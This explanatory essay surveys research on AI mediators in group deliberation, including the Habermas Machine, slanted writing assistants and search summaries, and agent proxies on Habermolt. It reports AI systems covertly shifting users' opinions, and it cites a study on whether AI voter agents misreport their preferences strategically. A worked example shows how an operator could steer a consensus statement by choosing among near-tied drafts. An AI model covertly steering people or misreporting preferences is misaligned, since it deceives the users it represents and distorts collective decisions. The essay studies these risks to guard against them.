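*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* tested an AI that contributed no text for the group. In the study, 1,173 participants in the United States read a neutral introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their position, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some chatted with an AI that asked what they thought, which of their beliefs they knew to be true and which they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Some wrote answers to much the same questions on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video.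 All participants then discussed the policy in groups of three, without any AI.

A language model rated how well people justified their claims, how respectfully they treated counterarguments, and how constructively they looked for agreement. Discussions scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher after the AI's questions than after the video, so roughly 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the typical video group. Writing answers alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members started on different sides.

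One reason for caution is that the same model, Google's Gemma, asked the questions and rated the discussions. People who had just chatted with Gemma for seven minutes might have picked up a style of argument that it rates highly. Its ratings agreed well with those of a stronger Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages, which makes this less of a worry.

The AI led people to change their positions earlier, but not to move further by the end. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the AI shifted by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, while those who had watched the video shifted by 0.24. During the discussion, the video group moved more, by 0.70 points against 0.55. From start to finish, the average change was 0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with written questions and 0.79 with the video. The stages add up to more than the total because some people moved one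 way and then back. The direction of change also didn't differ between the conditions. This is stronger evidence against steering than the similar totals, because an AI could push people towards one side without increasing total movement.

The researchers also suggest that the AI may have prepared groups to reach deeper consensus. The gap between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points during discussion in the AI condition and by 0.37 in the video condition. This difference could easily be due to chance, according to a rough calculation from the reported significance levels.

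Separate groups in the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly moved the same way on prisons and asylum, and the comparison with the video group shows that such shifts can also happen without a shared AI mediator. In the self-reflection experiment, average support fell by 0.34 points for facial recognition and 0.33 for Medicaid work requirements, whether or not participants had talked to an AI. However, participants in that experiment had all read the same introduction to the policy, while the assembly's members had no such briefing.

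### Writing with a slanted assistant

An AI mediator's slant is hard to study because it depends on what the group has written. Studies of writing assistants avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses which side the AI takes.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that offered suggestions as they typed and that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A separate panel of 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts. The side the assistant argued affected what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

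Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in the article that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman, Jakesch and others, *Science Advances*, March 2026) extended this work with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The suggestions moved people more than reading prewritten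 arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people who accept a suggestion end up writing the argument themselves, and stating a view in one's own words can make it more convincing.

The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that she was surprised that neither approach reduced the shift. This weakens one test of genuine convergence, which is to tell people how a text was chosen and ask whether they stand by their new opinion. If people keep a view that a biased assistant gave them even after they learn about the bias, that is weak evidence that they reached it through good reasons.

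*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how an opinionated writing assistant could shift people's opinions without anyone accepting a claim they disbelieve. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they did not consider the ones it left out. Suppose a woman can think of three points in favour of standardized tests and three against, all of which she finds reasonable. If the assistant suggests only the three in favour, she can honestly accept each of them and still write a one-sided post. The study did not test this mechanism directly, and its findings concern assistants with a definite slant, so they may not apply to neutral ones.

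The Habermas Machine's participants are better protected in one way, because they write their opinions before they see any AI text. But a participant who rates the four AI-written statements fairly and agrees only with what seems reasonable may still overlook an objection that all four omit.

### Reading a slanted summary

People's opinions also shift towards AI text that they only read. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results pages on publicly debated issues. Some pages included an AI-written summary that took a side, and others had no summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but had no greater effect on intentions or policy support.

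Search summaries and group statements may influence opinion in different ways, because a search summary is about a subject and a group statement is about the people in the group. Readers can check a search summary against the results below it, but participants can't check a group statement this way, though they can at least tell whether it leaves out their own opinion.

### What goes with movement towards the AI's text

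| What the AI contributed | Study | People | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recaps and questions in a discussion of charities | Parisi and colleagues | 879 | Money moved between charities; no significant gain in agreement |
| Summaries, nudges and objections in a task with a right answer | Córdova and colleagues | 414 | More unanimous votes, most of them correct |
| Descriptions by AI players | Chen and colleagues | 79 | Humans moved towards the AI players' wording once these made up a third of the group |
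| Private questions before a discussion | *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | 1,173 | Better discussion; no difference in the total change of opinion |
| Slanted writing suggestions, 2023 | Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | Posts and later opinions moved towards the AI's side |
| Slanted writing suggestions, 2026 | *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | 2,582 | Attitudes moved towards the AI's side |
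| Slanted search summaries | *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* | 2,004 | Attitudes and policy support moved towards the summary |

Opinions moved towards the AI's position when the AI supplied ready-made content that consistently favoured one side. The effect was stronger when people wove that content into their own writing than when they read finished arguments. An AI that supplied only questions improved the discussion but did not affect people's final opinions. The facilitators in the charity experiment fall between these cases. They mostly repeated what the humans had proposed, which was enough to shift a decision.

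The Habermas Machine has one of the two features associated with influence in these experiments, since it supplies finished text for people to adopt. It lacks the other, a fixed direction, and participants read its statements instead of writing with them. It would therefore probably move people less than a slanted writing assistant does. But people who read a group statement also learn what their group thinks, beyond the argument a writing assistant would offer, and none of these experiments measured how much that adds.

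The studies differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only a rough guide. It may also exaggerate the difference between slanted and neutral systems, because influence is much easier to detect when the experimenter has chosen its direction. If an assistant argues that social media is bad, researchers can check whether participants moved toward that view. A mediator's slant can vary from group to group, so its effects might cancel out in the average. Parisi and colleagues found the shift in donations only because they looked at each charity separately, since it did not show up in their overall measure of agreement. Such a shift might not show up in the group agreement score from the Habermas Machine's experiments either.

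## Who can steer the statement, and design changes that limit influence

In the charity experiment, the AI facilitators moved money away from the women's fund without being asked. Someone could use an AI mediator to produce a shift like that on purpose. The mediator would only have to write several drafts that the group would like about equally well but that lean in different directions. It wouldn't need a stance of its own or any skill at persuasion.

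### Four drafts with nearly equal approval

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Priya and Quentin are in favour, Sam and Tom are against, and Ruth is undecided. The machine has written four drafts, all calling for better political education in schools. Everyone wants that, so nobody strongly dislikes any of the drafts. The table shows the reward model's predictions of how much each person will agree with each draft, on a seven-point scale. The last row gives each draft's position, from 0 (against lowering the voting age) to 1 (in favour).

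| | A: votes at 16 in local elections | B: a trial in a few towns | C: keep 18, review in five years | D: keep 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Quentin | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Ruth | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Sam | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Tom | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Average | 5.18 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Slant | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

B and C have the same average, and A and D are only slightly lower. The operator (the organisation running the machine) could treat any draft within 0.15 points of the best average as good enough and choose among those itself. All four drafts would qualify. An operator campaigning for votes at 16 would return A, and one campaigning against them would return D. Either choice would lower the predicted average by at most 0.12 points. For comparison, the 2022 model's statements got 0.47 points less agreement from members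 whose opinions it never received than from the other members. The participants probably wouldn't notice, and the operator could truthfully report that the group approved of the statement.

The Habermas Machine holds a simulated election instead, and B wins it, beating every other draft by three votes to two. But the operator still decides which drafts enter the election. Even if the votes are counted correctly, C wins if a quality filter discards B, and A wins if it discards both B and C. The operator could also rerun the procedure, since the machine writes different drafts each time. If half of all runs end with a statement in favour of lowering the voting age, four runs have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one.

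It is unclear how often real drafts are this close. The 2022 experiment on welfare functions suggests that near-ties may be common, because people rated the statements almost the same whichever of three rules was used to choose them. The rules may often have picked the same statement, though, which would also explain the result. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism for making its candidate statements diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. If all the drafts in a round share a slant, the language model has what Blair and Larson call "a new form of agenda control".

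Participants have some protection because they rank several statements themselves and can criticize the winner. An operator can therefore choose only among statements the group would accept. On a question that divides the group, however, these may include statements on both sides.

### The question, the instructions and the use of the result

An operator can influence the outcome by choosing the question. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out six levels of public control over decisions about AI, and the scheme fits other decisions too. At the lowest level, an authority decides alone. At the next, it decides when to consult the public, chooses the question, and interprets the answer as it sees fit. A council trying an AI mediator would probably start at this second level. The highest level is the only one at which democratic processes also determine when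 and how such processes take place.

The operator also writes the generator's instructions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the voice and meaning of the original text. The models still shifted the opinions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism, even among rewritten posts that stayed on the writer's side of the issue. When the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the instructions, the shifts changed accordingly. For instance, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative. Participants in a deliberation would not normally see such an instruction.

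These shifts can accumulate if people keep reading one another through the same system. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, an AI edit changes an expressed opinion x, between 0 and 1, into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν (nu) is the opinion that the system treats as neutral and m is how much of the original survives. Each person then repeatedly averages her initial opinion with the edited opinions of the people she reads. Suppose opinions start at an average of 0.50, ν is 0.80, m is 0.9, and everyone gives 30 per cent of the weight to her initial view. A single edit turns 0.50 into 0.53. If everyone in the network is equally influential, the average opinion eventually settles at about 0.56, so the final shift is almost twice as large as that of one edit. One session with the Habermas Machine involves too few exchanges for this to matter much, but a platform that put all its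 discussions through the same mediator would be closer to the model.

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues warned that a system able to persuade people "could learn to present arguments in a manipulative or coercive manner", and said that research on the topic should include ways to prevent this. They also warned that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous when it isn't, or use it to justify an otherwise unwarranted course of action. Neither misuse requires changing the system. For example, a minister who has already decided to keep the voting age at 18 could commission a deliberation, receive draft D, and cite it as the reason for the decision. Revel and Pénigaud list this kind of after-the-fact justification among the dangerous uses of AI-generated collective judgements.

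The warning about persuasion concerned what a model might learn to do. In the example with four drafts, the operator gets a statement that favors the operator's view even though the model has not learned to persuade.

### Participants who misstate their views

Participants can also try to steer the statement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people state their preferences sincerely, and that a group statement may miss the real common ground if they don't.

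Suppose the five people now vote on the four drafts themselves. Sam and Tom both like D best, then C, B and A. If everyone votes sincerely, B wins. But if Sam and Tom put B last, A beats B by four votes to one, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by three to two. No draft beats all the others, and under the Schulze method A and C tie for first place, so whoever breaks the tie decides which side the statement takes. Sam and Tom have given up a certain win for B for a chance of getting C, which they prefer, at the risk of getting A, which they like least.

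To do this on purpose, Sam and Tom would need to know roughly how the others will vote, and in the experiments participants could not talk to each other. The simulated election is harder to manipulate this way, because participants affect it only through what they write and can't easily predict how the machine will respond to a given paragraph. Tessler and colleagues still expect that some people could learn to manipulate the result after using the system repeatedly. Their experiments provide little evidence about this, since no real policy depended on the outcome.

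Text that participants submit can also distort what the machine writes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) examines this risk in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Ovadya and colleagues include robustness to adversarial behaviour among the qualities a process should have before an organisation makes its results binding. They also want outsiders to be able to see and understand how a process reached its result.

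### Changing the score and correcting the ballot

The reward model learned from rankings that people gave after reading the drafts, so its score mixes how well a draft fits a person's opinion with how much it influenced that opinion. Developers could instead score how well a draft fits the opinion the person wrote beforehand. To collect training data, they could show outside judges a written opinion and a draft, and ask how well the draft represents the opinion. Even a judge who finds the draft's argument convincing may notice that the participant never said anything like it.

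Blair and Larson's token-by-token method already works in a similar way. But a similar score did worse than the trained reward model at predicting people's real rankings in Google DeepMind's tests, so groups would probably like the resulting statements less. This approach would also penalize good ideas that nobody in the group had thought of, such as the proposal for non-coercive ways of raising turnout. A compromise would be to keep the approval score and use fit only to choose between drafts with nearly equal approval. If the operator fixed this rule in advance, it would have less freedom to choose drafts by their direction.

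Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the machine's predictions about them, so that each person could correct their predicted ranking before the count. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) measured similar errors in a related system. Their language model used people's survey answers and ratings of four other statements to predict how they would rate a statement about abortion policy. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When a person had given two statements different ratings, the model put them in the right order 87.4 per cent of the time. Most of its mistakes occurred when the true ratings were close, as Ruth's are for drafts B and C, so corrections could matter most in near-ties.

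But checking a ballot takes time. Sixteen drafts of average length come to about 2,000 words, and reading them all may change a participant's mind. Checking would also make strategic voting easier, because a participant could change the ranking directly instead of guessing which paragraph would produce it. Tessler and colleagues mention a less demanding option, in which the system asks a clarifying question when it is very unsure what someone would prefer. This could help people who don't write in standard English, since language models may predict their preferences less accurately. No experiment has shown whether either option would reduce a mediator's influence.

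### Auditing for slant

Tessler and colleagues recommend continued checks on whether slanted statements move people's opinions. These checks don't alter the algorithm, but the operator can use them to decide when to change it. The original tests found no relationship between slant and opinion change, but they were imprecise. If the true relationship were as large as the estimate for the main cohorts, a new study would need roughly eleven times as much data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Collecting that much would be feasible for an operator running thousands of deliberations, but not for a council running a few.

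Operators could also test the machine without participants. They could give it the opinions of four supporters and one opponent of a policy, then equally well-argued opinions from four opponents and one supporter, and check whether the two statements lean equally far in opposite directions. Unlike the original tests, this could detect a slant that is the same in every group. It would not show whether that slant changes anyone's opinion.

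Tsirtsis and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on "Explain this post", a feature of X that uses the Grok model to add context to posts. Following X's public implementation, they gave Grok posts on both sides of the abortion debate. Grok's context supported the post's stance more often when the post was pro-life than pro-choice. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions.

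The audit was possible because X had published how the feature works. Requiring operators to publish a mediator's instructions, filters and tie-breaking rule would make it harder for them to steer the mediator unnoticed. But publication would also give strategic participants more information to work with, and outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the published version is the one in use.

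### Smaller groups and open disagreement

With a thousand participants, hardly anyone could check a statement against the opinions behind it, because at an average of 65 words each, the opinions would total 65,000 words. Tessler and colleagues suggest tables of ten, which would make checking easier because each table's opinions would total about 650 words. The algorithm would stay much the same but run 111 times, once for each of the 100 tables, once to merge the statements within each of ten clusters of tables, and once to merge the ten results. If participants could read one another's opinions, each table could check its own statement, and anyone could spot a biased merger by comparing the statements before and after it.

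This is still a proposal. The closest evidence Tessler and colleagues cite is earlier research in which a language model summarized whole books part by part.

Dividing people into tables also creates a new way to steer the statement. If every merger follows the majority, 216 people could decide the statement for all 1,000, provided someone placed six of them at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Electoral districts can produce the same effect. Assigning people to tables at random would make this very unlikely, but a minority spread evenly across the tables could still lose at every table.

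Another option is to require the generator to report disagreements. For the group discussing the voting age, it might write: "All five of us want better political education. Three of us would rather try votes at 16 in a few towns than keep the voting age at 18, and two would not." An operator would find it harder to bias a statement like this, because participants can check the numbers against the group's votes. Reporting the split also makes it harder to present a divided decision as unanimous. Tessler and colleagues did not test whether such statements change people's opinions less than statements that begin "We believe".

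The drawback is that a council looking for a recommendation doesn't get one. The wording can still favour a side, for instance by describing one position in more detail. The two people in the minority also learn that they are outnumbered, which might lead them to give in, though the information would be accurate.

### Several statements instead of one

Fish and colleagues call their approach *generative social choice* because it applies the theory of voting to options that a language model generates. Their system returns a set of statements instead of a single one for the whole group, and each statement is meant to represent an equal share of the participants.

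For 100 people and five statements, the language model starts, roughly, by looking for a statement that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. The system adds this statement to the set, assigns those 20 people to it, and repeats the process with the remaining 80 until it has five statements. It never considers the approval of the whole group, so the selection doesn't favor a text that wins over people on the other side.

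Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies a condition they call *balanced justified representation*. If at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement "excellent", at least one of them must be matched with a statement she rates excellent or better. The same holds for every other level of rating. This protects a minority of 20 per cent in a way that an election with one winner does not. But it is a fairly weak guarantee for each individual, since the other 19 might still get statements they like less. The proof also assumes that the model predicts every rating perfectly and always finds the best possible statement.

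To test the method, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and produced five statements from their answers. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched each statement to 20 of them. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

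Much of this success probably comes just from offering five statements. When the researchers simply asked a language model to write five statements from the same survey answers, 78 of the 100 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The researchers also matched people to statements so that the average rating was as high as possible, which makes both methods look better. They could not establish whether either set of statements met the condition in practice.

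In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the guarantee to imperfect predictions, so that it weakens as the model's errors grow instead of failing altogether. They also cap the total number of words and divide the space in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, giving each side a statement of equal length would make the group look evenly divided. Their rule gives the majority's opinion nine tenths of the space. In tests on drug reviews and suggestions for improving a city, the system outperformed four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

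However, this approach leaves the group without a text everyone can sign. If a council has to act, someone must still choose among the five statements or negotiate a compromise, and that person gains some of the power the mediator has lost. Participants and the public can at least see which statements the council rejected.

### AI representatives that do the approving

If reading a statement can change people's minds, one way to avoid this is to have a proxy read it for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Michiel Bakker, who helped develop the Habermas Machine, is one of the researchers.

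An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views, called its memory. It then regularly checks for new deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion in her name, can propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposals. The system uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the agents' rankings. When someone adds a proposal, the system places it in the middle of each agent's ranking until the agent next checks. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

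In this system, a statement can win without any human reading it, so it doesn't need to persuade people. The main concern is whether the agents rank statements as their users would. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

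Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and the people who gave them may differ from other users. But Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's tendencies replace some of the agent's information about its user. If so, a company that supplies the model for many agents could influence every deliberation those agents join, even unintentionally.

Habermolt has clearly documented safeguards. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time, and the system recalculates the result. Each week, a language model looks for the agent action most likely to have misrepresented the user, and the site emails them a link to review it.

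Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents the site hosts have ever revised one of their agent's opinions. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many may never have looked. The proposal to let participants correct predicted rankings may also go little used, although people in a live session would at least be present and paying attention. When a user corrects an opinion, the agent can apply the correction to future deliberations, but its opinions in similar past ones don't change. The site also has no way to distinguish between a user correcting the agent's mistake and a user changing her own mind.

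Low and colleagues also compared the site's method with nine other ways of producing a group statement, using ten deliberations and two language models as judges. The site's method produced the most representative statements, but they were vague. The judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, while statements produced by a single request to a language model to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges rated how well a statement represented each user by consulting the agent's notes about that user. If those notes are wrong, a statement can score well and still misrepresent the users.

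Agents might also vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) proposes testing this by giving language models preferences and a voting rule, then checking whether they misreport those preferences when that would get them a better result. Habermolt's agents have an obvious opportunity to do this because they rank their own proposals alongside everyone else's. Low and colleagues expected this to make the winning statements less representative, but the methods in their comparison that separated writing from ranking did worse.
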